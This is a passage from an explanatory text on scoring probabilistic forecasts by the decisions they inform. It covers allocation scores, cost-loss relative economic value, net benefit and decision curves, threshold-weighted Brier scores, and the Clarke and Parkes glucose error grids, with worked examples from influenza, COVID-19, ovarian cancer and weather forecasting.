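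The formula assumes that the stated probabilities are calibrated. If lows follow 30% of the forecasts that say 8%, a user with a threshold of 10% will wait when they should act. The losses also must not already include the chance of the event, because the formula multiplies them by that chance and would count the risk twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that this can happen with recurrent blood clots, where a new clot is both the event being predicted and the harm that treatment should prevent.

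### A three-step recipe

Many decisions offer more than two actions or have losses that grow gradually. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, give a procedure that covers these too:

1. State the loss for every action and outcome.
2. Find the action that has the lowest expected loss according to the forecast.
3. When the outcome is known, score the forecast by the loss that this action incurs.

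With penalties of 1 and 9, a forecast of 15% leads the user to act, so it scores 1 if no low follows and 0 if one does. A forecast of 5% leads the user to wait, so it scores 9 if a low follows and 0 otherwise. The final score is the average over all forecasts, and lower is better.

Any score built this way is proper. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) proves this in one line. Suppose a forecaster believes the distribution P but reports Q. Let a(P) and a(Q) be the best actions under each, and take expected losses under P. Then

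expected loss of a(Q) ≥ expected loss of a(P)

because a(P) is by definition the action with the lowest expected loss under P. So forecasters cannot expect to improve their score by reporting something they don't believe.

Scores designed without a decision in mind often lack this property. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* gives the example of a score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who believes an outbreak has a 70% chance expects 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 points for reporting 70%, but 0.7 points for reporting 100%.

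A score from the recipe can still fail to distinguish very different forecasts. At a threshold of 10%, forecasts of 11% and 95% always get the same score, since the user acts on both. A forecaster who exaggerates may therefore score as well as an honest one, though never better on average. This is fine for a user whose threshold is 10%, but somebody who acts only at 50% would act on the 95% forecast and not the 11% one, and the score doesn't reflect that difference. Separating two good models can also take a long record, because only the occasions on which they lead to different actions count.

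Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, tried the approach on two weather models, the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble and an AI model called ArchesWeatherGen. One task was protecting crops from frost. An unprotected crop was lost entirely at or below a critical temperature, partly lost less than 3 °C above it, and unharmed at warmer temperatures. The two models had similar CRPS for temperature, but at 15 days ahead, using the AI model lowered costs by up to 15% for hardy crops and raised them by up to 11% for crops damaged by mild cold. In another task, wind farms had to promise an amount of power in advance, and the models differed little. Raeth and Ludwig suspect this is because the wind farms' choices depend on the whole range of wind speeds, much as the CRPS does.

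These results show that a ranking can depend on the crop, but they don't show how much it would for real farmers. Raeth and Ludwig invented the costs, used a single year of forecasts and checked each model against a different weather record. At 15 days ahead neither model can predict much about a particular night, so some of the difference between them may come from how well each one reproduces the usual climate.

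### Sharing out a limited supply

Gerding and colleagues developed the method for a harder case, in which an official must divide K units of a medical resource among several sites. The loss is the total unmet need. The official minimizes the expected loss under the forecast by giving every site the same probability of having enough. If one site were more likely to run short than another, moving a little supply to it from the other would reduce the expected unmet need.

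They work through an example with two sites whose forecast distributions are exponential with means 1 and 4. With ten units to allocate, the best split under these forecasts is 2 and 8, which gives each site an 86% chance of having enough. The needs turn out to be 1 and 10, so the first site has one unit left over and the second is two units short. Because the total need was 11, one unit would have gone unmet even with perfect foresight. The allocation score counts only the avoidable shortage, 2 − 1 = 1. With five units, the split would be 1 and 4, leaving six units of need unmet, but the score would be 0 because no other split could do better.

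Doubling the forecast means to 2 and 8 leads to the same split of the ten units and the same score. The CRPS differs, though. Summed over both sites, it is 4.9 for the original forecast and 3.0 for the doubled one, which came closer to the actual needs. An official deciding how many units to buy should prefer the doubled forecast, but one who already has ten to share out has no reason to.

Gerding and colleagues then scored real forecasts from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of daily hospital admissions from many teams. They imagined 15,000 units of a resource, one for each new patient, and had every model divide them among the 50 states and Washington, DC, two weeks ahead. For comparison they also divided the supply by population, which needs no forecast. On January 3, 2022, near the peak of the Omicron wave, hospitals admitted 19,581 patients, so a shortage was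 unavoidable. These are some of the results for that day, where lower is better in both columns:

| Method | Avoidable unmet need (patients) | Mean weighted interval score |
|---|---|---|
| CU-select | 669 | 133 |
| Division by population | 865 | – |
| Hub's combined forecast | 873 | 159 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 91 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 102 |
| UVA-Ensemble | 2,469 | 213 |

JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best weighted interval score of the ten models but the third-worst allocation score. Its forecasts were closer to the truth in many states, but allocating by them gave too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select tended to forecast too few patients, which greatly worsened its interval score, but it was better at predicting which states would need more than others.

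Over 13 weeks the two scores agreed much more. Of the nine models that submitted forecasts every week, the same four ranked highest on both scores, but in a different order. JHUAPL-SLPHospEns was first on the interval score and fourth on allocation. The Hub's combined forecast had the lowest average avoidable need, 389 patients compared with 464 for division by population, a skill score of 0.16 relative to the population rule. None of the other eight models beat that rule. The weighted interval score can't be used for this comparison because it applies only to forecasts, and the population rule doesn't produce one.

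The study is only an illustration, since nobody allocated anything and real patients don't all need the same resource. The teams also didn't know their forecasts would be scored this way. Gerding and colleagues reconstructed full distributions from the 23 quantiles each team had submitted per state, and scoring reconstructed forecasts after the fact is not proper. For future rounds, they suggest announcing the score and asking teams to submit the allocations themselves. The models' ranks for January 3 were fairly stable across supplies from 200 to 60,000 units.

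The score also excludes vaccines and anything else that changes how many people fall ill. Acting on a glucose forecast changes the outcome too, so anyone calculating the loss from a forecast using an old recording has to assume what the action would have done.

### Where the losses come from

Raeth and Ludwig found no published explicit cost function for any weather decision, and they note that such figures may be commercially or politically sensitive. More information is available in medicine, starting with data on patient outcomes, as in the ovarian cancer example. But Wynants and colleagues caution that reliable figures are rare and may not apply in other settings. Where waiting lists are long, for instance, a false positive does more harm because it delays someone else's treatment.

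Cost studies combine several kinds of harm. Health economists often count quality-adjusted life-years, which merge length and quality of life into one number. Including money requires judging how much a year of good health is worth. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues turn such judgments into a limit on how many people it is worth treating to prevent one bad event. If the limit is 50 and the treatment halves the risk, treatment is justified only above a risk of 1 ÷ (50 × 0.5), or 4%.

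It is often easier to ask clinicians how many false alarms they would accept for each event caught. An answer of 16 gives a threshold of 1/17, or about 6%. In *Utility of pre‐operative haemoglobin concentration to guide peri‐operative blood tests*, a study of hip and knee replacements, the thresholds run from 0.1% to 1%, which means accepting between 999 and 99 unneeded rounds of testing for each needed one. Clinicians can also name thresholds directly. For *Update of a prediction model for postoperative shoulder stiffness*, four surgeons chose 25%, 15% and 10% in advance. They based these on the fact that about 10% of patients develop stiffness, which is a weak basis because it doesn't show how bad stiffness is compared with some extra physiotherapy. In the surveys used to build the glucose error grids, clinicians judged the risk of errors instead.

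Another method is to show people the consequences of different thresholds and let them choose one. The hospital program in *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* gives clinical teams the number of alerts, the share that are correct and the share of events caught at several thresholds. This is practical, but the choice depends on staffing and the quality of the model as well as the harm to patients, so a scorer should be careful about reusing the threshold to compare other models.

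Guidelines also contain losses, though these are usually unstated. A guideline that recommends treatment above a risk of 10% implies that the benefit of treating someone who needs it is nine times the harm of treating someone who doesn't. But official bodies can disagree about the threshold. Wynants and colleagues report that in 2013 American heart associations lowered the accepted thresholds for preventing cardiovascular disease, and that a US government task force later raised them.

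### When people disagree about the losses

Physicians and patients tend to value outcomes differently, and Wynants and colleagues argue that the patients' views ultimately matter more. Patients also differ from one another. In the formula that Djulbegovic and colleagues propose, someone who minds the harms of treatment twice as much as another person has a threshold twice as high.

If a parent wants an alarm at a 5% chance of a low and an office worker wants one at 20%, averaging their losses can produce a threshold, such as 12%, that suits neither. It is better to score the forecasts at both thresholds and at several in between. If one forecast has the lower loss throughout, the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. If the ranking changes, the two users may need different forecasts. Anyone who has to pick one for both must decide whose losses count for more. Wynants and colleagues recommend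 setting the range of thresholds by asking for the highest and lowest number of false positives that a reasonable person would tolerate.

When a single number is unavoidable, Schneider and colleagues suggest averaging the losses across thresholds, with explicit weights for how plausible each threshold is. General-purpose scores already contain such weights. The percentage of correct classifications puts all its weight on a threshold of 50%, where misses and false alarms are equally harmful. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), spreads its weight evenly from 0 to 100%. If all plausible thresholds for a glucose alarm lie between 5% and 20%, then 85% of the Brier score's weight falls on implausible thresholds. The log score gives the most weight to thresholds near 0 and 100%, where one kind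 of error does almost no harm.

No choice of threshold can settle disagreements about fairness. The allocation score counts each unmet need equally wherever it occurs, but Gerding and colleagues suggest that a higher loss may be appropriate where people are more vulnerable. They also accept that some users, such as officials who follow forecasts to inform the public about an outbreak, may be unable to state a loss function.

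## Scoring forecasts used for yes-or-no decisions

Many forecasts serve a decision with only two options, such as whether to grit a road, operate on a tumor or eat sugar before bed. When the choice is whether to protect against an event, let C be the loss from protecting and L the loss that protection would prevent. For a given probability of the event, the best choice depends only on the ratio C/L. A scorer who doesn't know a user's losses can therefore plot how well a forecast would serve users at each ratio. Meteorologists usually plot relative economic value, and medical researchers plot net benefit. The curves look different but are calculated from the same counts of hits, misses and false alarms.

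### Relative economic value

The calculation needs a record of past forecasts and outcomes:

1. Choose a cost-loss ratio, and assume that the user protects whenever the forecast probability is above it.
2. Add up the user's expense, counting C for each time they protect and L for each event that strikes without protection.
3. Do the same for the baseline forecast, normally the event's historical frequency. Since this never changes, the user either always protects or never does.
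4. Do the same for a perfect forecast, which leads the user to protect only before events.

The value is the saving from the forecast as a share of the saving from a perfect one:

value = (baseline's expense − forecast's expense) ÷ (baseline's expense − perfect forecast's expense)

This is the skill score formula with expense as the score. A value of 0 means the user could have done as well without the forecast, and a negative value means the forecast cost them money. Repeating the calculation for other ratios gives a curve.

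Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the cost-loss model to Anders Ångström, who wrote about the effectiveness of weather warnings in 1922. Thompson and Brier used it in 1955 to study the economic utility of forecasts, and in the 1960s Murphy connected it to scores for probability forecasts. In 2000, Richardson applied relative economic value to the European weather centre's ensemble. An ensemble is a set of slightly different weather-model runs, and the share of runs that contain an event serves as its probability.

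One of Richardson's examples is rain of more than 1 mm in a day, forecast five days ahead for the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. The yes-or-no forecast from a single model run had a value of up to 0.4 for users with a C/L near 0.3, but none for users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. Users whose protection is very cheap relative to the loss do best to protect every day, because following a yes-or-no forecast would leave them unprotected on days that may turn out wet. The ensemble's probabilities had more value at every ratio and helped a much wider range of users, because each user could choose the probability at which to act.

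For yes-or-no forecasts, the curve peaks where C/L equals the frequency of the event. At that point, always protecting and never protecting cost the same, so a user without a forecast has no basis for choosing between them. The height of the peak is the share of events that the forecast predicted minus the share of non-events for which it gave a false alarm.

### Seven influenza seasons

Gerlee and colleagues brought the method to epidemic forecasting with data from FluSight, a challenge that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs. They imagined an official who must decide, as influenza starts to spread, whether to prepare for a severe season by promoting vaccination and adding capacity for it. A season counted as severe if influenza-like illness accounted for more than 6.6% of outpatient visits at the peak. A model called CU-BMA gave these probabilities:

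| Season starting in | 2010 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast probability of a severe season | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.3% | 9.3% | 38.5% | 1.8% | 54.5% |
| Severe? | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

(The 2011 season is missing because influenza activity never rose far enough to trigger a forecast.)

Suppose preparing costs 0.2 and an unprepared severe season costs 1. An official who follows CU-BMA prepares twice, in 2015 and 2017, and spends 0.4. The study's baseline probability is 32%, which is above the 20% threshold for preparing, so an official who follows it prepares in all seven seasons and spends 1.4. An official with a perfect forecast would have spent 0.2. CU-BMA's value is therefore (1.4 − 0.4) ÷ (1.4 − 0.2), or 0.83.

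The same steps at other ratios give the rest of the curve:

| C/L | CU-BMA official prepares in | Baseline official prepares in | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 2014, 2015, 2017 | All seven seasons | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 2015, 2017 | All seven seasons | 0.83 |
| 0.35 | 2015, 2017 | None | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 2017 | None | 1 |
| 0.6 | None | None | 0 |

These impressive numbers depend mostly on a single forecast, because the table contains only one severe season. If CU-BMA had given 2017 a probability of 15% instead of 54.5%, the official with a C/L of 0.2 would not have prepared, and the value would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.17.

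Using always preparing as the baseline also inflates the model's value. Only one of the seven seasons was severe, so never preparing would have cost 1.0, less than the 1.4 for always preparing. Richardson's version of the formula uses whichever of the two cost less over the record as the baseline. This lowers CU-BMA's value at 0.2 to 0.75, which is still high.

Gerlee and colleagues had no estimate of the real C/L, so they averaged each model's value over all ratios from 0.05 to 0.95. CU-BMA had the highest average, 0.47, followed by ReichLab-KDE with 0.06, even though ReichLab-KDE uses only data from past seasons. The other five models averaged below zero: −0.10 for each of two Delphi models, −0.18 for LANL-DBM, −0.24 for ReichLab-KCDE and −2.60 for CU-EAKFC-SIRS. On FluSight's own log score, CU-BMA and ReichLab-KDE were the two worst models and the Delphi models were at the top, so Gerlee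 and colleagues found no clear relationship between the two scores.

Most of the negative averages come from low ratios, where the loss from a missed severe season is large compared with the cost of preparing. At a C/L of 0.05, a model that never led the official to prepare would have a value of −2.17, because the loss from the severe season is much larger than the cost of preparing every year. An average over all ratios therefore depends heavily on each model's forecast for 2017. The log-score ranking also covered FluSight's seasonal forecasts more generally, not just the chance of passing 6.6%. The comparison shows that the two rankings can disagree, but it is much too small to show which models an official should trust.

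### Net benefit and decision curves

In medicine the usual measure is net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. For n patients and a probability threshold t,

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The last factor is the odds at the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, each false positive counts one-ninth as much as a true positive.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through an example with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. In a test on 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumor. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, the results were:

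| Strategy | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the model | 414 | 164 | 0.443 |
| Advanced surgery for everyone | 434 | 460 | 0.428 |
| Advanced surgery for no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A decision curve plots the net benefit of each strategy against the threshold. The line for treating no one is flat at zero. The line for treating everyone starts near the prevalence (0.485 here), falls as the threshold rises because false positives count for more, and crosses zero where the threshold equals the prevalence. The best strategy for a reader is the one with the highest line at their own threshold. If the model's line is below either of the others at that point, patients would be better off without the model. Clinicians from several countries put the plausible thresholds for ovarian surgery between 5% and 40%, and ADNEX had the highest line throughout that range.

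The height of the curve means little by itself. The model's net benefit of 0.443 is close to the maximum of 0.485, but treating everyone already achieves 0.428. The difference of 0.014 is equivalent to finding 14 more cancers per 1,000 women with no extra unnecessary surgery. It can also be expressed as operations avoided. Compared with treating everyone, the model spares 296 women with benign tumors from advanced surgery but directs 20 women with cancer to conservative surgery. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, the 20 misses offset 180 of the spared operations, leaving a net saving of 116, or 13 per 100 women.

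Net benefit is closely tied to expected regret, the average loss beyond what perfect foresight would have cost. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, set the loss from an untreated event at 1 and the cost of treatment at c, so that c is both the cost-loss ratio and the threshold. Weighting false positives and misses by their losses, as in the previous section, gives

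expected regret = c × (false positives ÷ n) + (1 − c) × (misses ÷ n)

net benefit = prevalence − expected regret ÷ (1 − c)

At any one threshold, the model with the lowest regret therefore has the highest net benefit. Relative economic value equals 1 minus the forecast's regret divided by the baseline's. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX has a regret of 0.038, compared with 0.051 for treating everyone. A meteorologist would report this as a relative economic value of 0.25, while a clinician would report a net benefit of 0.44. The relative economic value is probably more informative, because it already accounts for the best strategy without a model.

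### What the Brier score and log loss average

The previous section mentioned that the Brier score gives equal weight to every threshold. The reason is a short calculation. Take one forecast probability s and a group of users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Everyone with a ratio below s acts. If the event does not occur, each of them has a regret of c, and the average over the whole group is

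∫₀ˢ c dc = s² ÷ 2

If the event does occur, the users with ratios above s are unprotected. Each has a regret of 1 − c, and the average over the group is

∫ₛ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − s)² ÷ 2

In both cases the result is half the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so the Brier score is twice the expected regret of these evenly spread users.

Log loss, the log score for yes-or-no events, comes from the same integrals with each user's regret divided by c(1 − c). The integrals then equal −ln(1 − s) if nothing happens and −ln s if the event occurs. A user with a ratio of 1% gets about 25 times the weight of a user with a ratio of 50%, and users with ratios between 1% and 9% together get about as much weight as those with ratios between 9% and 50%. The weighting is symmetric around 50%, so a ratio near 99% gets as much weight as one near 1%, although few users can have a ratio that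 high.

Neither weighting is likely to match the actual users of a particular forecast. Richardson lists cost-loss ratios from earlier studies: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. For heavy rain, which fell on about 2% of occasions, the European ensemble had a Brier skill score of only 0.06, but its value for some users with low ratios was around 0.6. The Brier skill score was low because it also counts the many imagined users with high ratios, who gain nothing from forecasts of such a rare event.

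The choice of score can also affect how a weather service uses its computing power. An ensemble gains little from more than 30 to 50 runs when judged by the Brier skill score. But Richardson found in an idealized study that gains could continue up to several hundred runs for a rare event and users with mostly low ratios. Some users need to distinguish a 1% chance from none, and an ensemble of 50 runs can't do that.

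### A criticism of the Brier score and a reply

In 2017 Assel and colleagues argued that the Brier score is a bad guide to clinical usefulness because it averages over thresholds that no clinician would consider. They simulated a disease that 20% of patients have. Flores and colleagues repeated the simulation with a million patients and added a version of the Brier score limited to thresholds between 5% and 20%. For the Brier columns lower is better, and for net benefit higher is better:

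| Test or rule | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% | Brier score for 5–20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Highly specific test | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Assume everyone has the disease | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Assume no one has it | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The sensitive test catches 95% of cases but flags half of healthy patients. The specific test catches half the cases and flags 5% of healthy patients. Because both tests give only yes-or-no results, their Brier scores equal the share of patients they get wrong. By this score, the sensitive test is worse than assuming that nobody is ill. Yet a doctor who would act once the risk of disease reaches 5% or 10% should choose the sensitive test.

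Flores and colleagues accept the point about implausible thresholds, but they answer that the problem lies in the range and not in averaging. If the plausible thresholds run from a to b, a scorer can average the regret over that range alone. The calculation requires only clipping, which means moving any number below a up to a and any number above b down to b. With y equal to 1 if the event occurred and 0 otherwise,

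bounded Brier score = [mean of (y − clipped forecast)² − mean of (y − clipped y)²] ÷ (b − a)

Suppose the range is 5% to 20%, the forecast is 60% and no event follows. Clipping turns the forecast into 0.20 and the outcome into 0.05, so the score is (0.04 − 0.0025) ÷ 0.15, or 0.25. Every user in the range acts on a forecast of 60%, and their average regret from acting needlessly is 0.125. The score is twice the average regret, as with the ordinary Brier score.

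The sensitive test ranks first under the bounded score. But the score averages over thresholds, so it can hide a change in ranking. Assuming that everyone has the disease is better than using the specific test at thresholds of 5% and 10%, and much worse at 20%. The bounded score puts the specific test slightly ahead of that assumption, which doesn't help a doctor whose threshold is 5%. A decision curve would show where the ranking changes.

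Flores and colleagues also applied their score to a real disagreement about thresholds. Doctors can prescribe tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer, but recommendations for the minimum risk that justifies it range from 1.66% to 3%. A model tuned for a 2% threshold had a Brier score of 0.0415, worse than the 0.0263 of three other models. Within the disputed range, however, its regret was about 18% lower than theirs, so choosing by Brier score would have meant rejecting the best model for this decision.

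Averaging net benefit over the range has a different meaning, though it may seem simpler. Net benefit fixes the gain from treating a true positive at 1 for every patient, whereas regret fixes the loss from leaving disease untreated and allows the harm of treatment to vary. Flores and colleagues consider regret more realistic for prostate cancer, where patients may agree about the value of survival but differ over how much they mind the side effects of treatment. The distinction disappears when all patients have the same threshold.

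Like a score for a single threshold, the bounded score is proper but doesn't distinguish between forecasts that lead every user to the same action. It also assumes that users take the stated probabilities at face value. Choosing a and b still requires the same clinical judgment as a decision curve.

### The measures that researchers report

Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to find which measures appeared in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, one each on machine learning, fairness and health. Among papers that predicted a yes-or-no outcome, accuracy, the share of correct classifications, appeared in about 56% at the machine learning conference and 61% at the fairness conference. At the health conference, the most common measure was the ROC area, which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen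 case without it. It appeared in 79% of those papers. Proper scores such as the Brier score appeared in fewer than 15% of papers. A check with a stronger language model confirmed the general pattern, but people checked only a handful of papers, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Accuracy suits only decisions with a threshold of 50%, and few medical decisions have that threshold. The ROC area depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it does not reflect any threshold or loss. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the model's ROC area at 0.91, but even women who almost certainly have cancer would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

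One review judged 32 measures against two requirements. A measure should be proper, and it should either assess statistical performance alone or account correctly for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures meet both requirements, 14 meet one, and only the F1 score meets neither. F1 combines the share of events that a model detects with the share of its alarms that are correct. It ignores true negatives, such as patients who are correctly spared surgery.

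Recalibrating ADNEX shows why the first requirement matters. There were 23% more cancers than the model had predicted, and recalibration brought its probabilities closer to the observed frequencies. All the strictly proper measures improved, but accuracy, F1 and most other summaries of classification got markedly worse. A researcher who relied on those summaries would have rejected the better-calibrated model.

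The two papers disagree somewhat about the ROC area. Flores and colleagues object that, when decisions are independent, it lets the model's own forecasts determine how much each threshold counts. Van Calster and colleagues still recommend it for judging how well a model separates patients with and without the event. But they say no ROC area is high enough to show that a model is useful, and they want researchers to report it with a calibration plot, a decision curve and a plot of the predicted risks. For someone deciding whether to use a model, the decision curve is the most important of these.

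### Value curves for AI weather models

Developers of AI weather models have adopted relative economic value, especially for extremes. *GenCast* (2023), on Google DeepMind's AI ensemble, includes value curves over a range of cost-loss ratios. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) uses such curves to compare an ensemble with a single forecast. For winds in the top tenth of the local record, the ensemble's value one day ahead peaked at 0.34, compared with 0.23 for the single forecast. The ensemble helped users with ratios from 0.04 to 0.25, and the single forecast helped those with ratios from 0.08 to 0.28. Although the ensemble is better overall, a user with a ratio of 0.27 would have gained slightly from the single forecast and nothing from the ensemble. Neither forecast had any value from day 7.

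Some of these curves show the highest value a forecast could have, which may exceed what users would gain by taking its probabilities at face value. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a study of AI rain forecasts up to six hours ahead, tries every available probability threshold for each C/L and reports the highest value found. This in effect corrects poor calibration after the fact. The difference may be small when the record is large, since a developer can learn the correction from past data, but it can be very large when the record is small. In the influenza example, a threshold of 50% would have given CU-BMA a value of 1 at every C/L, because the one severe season happened to get the highest probability, but an official with a C/L of 0.6 who acted at 60% would have gained nothing.

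(A Murphy diagram, which a later section explains, is a similar curve for forecasts of a quantity such as a glucose level.)

### Where the cost-loss model fails

In the simplest version of the model, protection prevents the whole loss. Often it prevents only part, but Richardson shows that the formulas still hold if the cost of acting is divided by the part of the loss that acting can prevent. Suppose eating sugar counts as a loss of 1 and an untreated low as 10, but the sugar prevents only 6 of the 10, perhaps because people eat it too late. The threshold rises from 1/10 to 1/6, or about 17%. Measuring outcomes by how much the user minds them, instead of in money, also allows for people who fear a large loss and would rather act early.

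Losses that change over time, like those of Dorrington's electricity buyer, are harder to handle. Losses can also depend on earlier errors. If a storm has already damaged a city's flood defenses, missing the next one may do twice as much harm. The total loss is then 3L for two misses in a row but 2L for two misses far apart, and counts of hits and misses don't distinguish the two cases. The best threshold also changes: while the loss is doubled, someone with a C/L of 0.2 should act at 10% instead of 20%.

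Repeated false alarms raise the threshold instead, because people may start ignoring warnings or switch off the alarm. If each false alarm does extra harm T by eroding trust, the threshold becomes (C + T) ÷ (L + T). With C at 1, L at 10 and T at 1, it rises from 10% to 18%.

*Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) adds both effects to relative economic value, with penalties that grow when misses or false alarms follow one another. It compares forecasts of extreme weather in cities from two systems run by the European weather centre, the physics-based IFS HRES and the AI-based AIFS. In some southern European cities, the physics-based system was better when protection was cheap because it caught more of the extremes, and the AI system was better when protection was expensive because it gave fewer false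 alarms. An ordinary value curve can also show this kind of reversal, but the paper's new result is that the value of the forecasts depended strongly on the assumed penalties.

*AI and Traditional Forecasts Deliver Different Economic Benefits, Study Finds*, Devdiscourse's news summary of the study, reports that the researchers tested penalties that doubled or quadrupled the cost of repeated errors in six Asian and six southern European cities. The forecasts' value often fell sharply, and wind forecasts sometimes had little or none left when the penalties rose quickly.

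The penalties are assumptions, and the study doesn't establish how fast losses compound or how quickly people stop heeding warnings. The *Reproducibility package for Assessing The Real-World Economic Value Of Weather Forecasts* contains five-day forecasts for only about one year, from March 2024 to March 2025, which can include only a few runs of consecutive extremes in any one city. The study gives scorers reason to check whether a ranking stays the same under such penalties, but it doesn't show that any particular penalty is right.

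Evidence about what users do would help to set the penalties, but most research on the value of forecasts doesn't provide it. *The Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, by Farkas, Linsenmeier and colleagues, reviewed 175 journal articles and 15 policy reports on agriculture, energy, transport and disaster risk. Most relied on theoretical models, fewer observed real users, and even fewer ran experiments.

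## Scoring clinical values with the Parkes and other error grids

A person who sees a glucose value can eat sugar, do nothing, take insulin or call for help, and the amount of insulin depends on the value. A score for one yes-or-no choice covers only part of these decisions. Error grids cover the whole range of glucose values, and clinicians have used them since the 1980s to judge glucose meters. A grid works as a loss function that assigns each combination of true and reported glucose a letter, instead of a number, for how bad the error is.

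### Plotting pairs and counting zones

Using a grid takes three steps:

1. Plot each pair of values as a point, with the reference value on the horizontal axis and the measured or forecast value on the vertical axis.
2. Find the zone that contains the point.
3. Report the percentage of points in each zone.

Correct values lie on the diagonal. Values above it are too high and can lead someone to ignore a low or take too much insulin. Values below it are too low and can lead someone to take sugar they don't need or leave a high untreated. Zone A surrounds the diagonal, and the other zones mostly lie further out.

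The two oldest grids in common use, Clarke and Parkes, both have zones A to E, but the letters have different meanings. The Clarke column here follows Profil's *error grid analysis*, a guide from a diabetes research company:

| Zone | Clarke: what the error leads to | Parkes: how much risk the error carries |
|---|---|---|
| A | The right decision | No effect on what the person does |
| B | A different decision that does no real harm | A changed action, with little or no effect on the outcome |
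| C | Overcorrection | A changed action that probably affects the outcome |
| D | Failure to give a necessary treatment | A changed action that could carry significant risk |
| E | The opposite of the right treatment | A changed action that could be dangerous |

The Parkes letters rank errors by risk, whereas Clarke's C, D and E are three kinds of mistake. On the Clarke grid, an error that would leave low blood glucose untreated gets a D whether the low is mild or severe.

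### The Clarke grid

William Clarke and colleagues published their grid in 1987. It assumes that people aim for 70 to 180 mg/dL and treat any reading outside that range. *R/ega.R*, the source file of a free package for the statistics language R, reduces the grid to a few rules, with all values in mg/dL:

- **A:** the reported value is within 20% of the reference, or the reference is below 58.3 and the reported value is below 70.
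- **C:** the reported value is above 180 and more than 110 above a reference that is itself over 70. A reference of 130 to 180 also gives a C if the reported value is below 1.4 × (reference − 130).
- **D:** the reference is below 70 or above 240, but the reported value is between 70 and 180. Zone A takes priority where the two overlap.
- **E:** the reference is 70 or less and the reported value is 180 or more, or the reference is 180 or more and the reported value is 70 or less.
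- **B:** everything else.

Two pairs from the earlier table of five readings show how the rules work. In the first, the true value is 60 and the forecast is 90, written 60/90 from here on. The forecast is 50% too high and falls within the target range, so the pair is in zone D. In the second, 280/320, the forecast is 14% too high, so the pair is in zone A.

The borders between zones are abrupt. When the true value is 60, a reading of 72 is in zone A and a reading of 73 is in zone D. When the true value is 200, a reading of 71 is in B and a reading of 70 is in E. Profil lists such jumps among the main criticisms of the grid, along with the small number of experts behind it and its failure to distinguish type 1 from type 2 diabetes. A jump makes some sense for a person who treats every reading below 70, because they act differently at 69 and 71, but few people follow the rule that strictly.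 Missing a true value of 69 is also much less dangerous than missing one of 40.

### The Parkes grid

*A new consensus error grid to evaluate the clinical significance of inaccuracies* (Parkes, Slatin and colleagues, 2000) replaced the treatment rules with a survey of 100 diabetes experts, who assigned errors to five categories of risk. The survey produced one grid for type 1 diabetes and another for type 2. Each grid has eight regions, because zones B, C and D appear both above and below the diagonal and zone E only above it. A point moving away from the diagonal passes through the zones in alphabetical order. The survey dates from 1994, but the coordinates of the zone borders did not appear until 2013, in a technical paper by Pfützner and colleagues.

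With the coordinates, anyone can assign a zone by hand. On the type 1 grid, the upper border of zone A runs in a straight line from the point (30, 50) to the point (140, 170). At a true value of 60 it is therefore at

50 + (60 − 30) × (170 − 50) ÷ (140 − 30) = 82.7

The border between B and C runs from (50, 80) to (70, 110), so it passes through (60, 95). A forecast of 90 is between the two borders, so it is in zone B. On the type 2 grid, zone A extends up to 92 at 60, so the same forecast is in zone A. The other pair, 280/320, is in zone A on both grids.

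The grids disagree about many other forecasts for a true value of 60:

| Forecast when glucose is 60 | Clarke | Parkes type 1 | Parkes type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | A | A | A |
| 80 | D | A | A |
| 90 | D | B | A |
| 110 | D | C | B |
| 150 | D | C | C |
| 200 | E | D | C |
| 280 | E | D | D |

The Clarke and Parkes grids disagree because Clarke's zone D depends only on whether the error prevents a necessary treatment, which a forecast of 90 during a mild low does. The Parkes experts judged how much harm would probably follow, and they evidently expected little from an untreated mild low. They tolerated larger errors in type 2 diabetes than in type 1.

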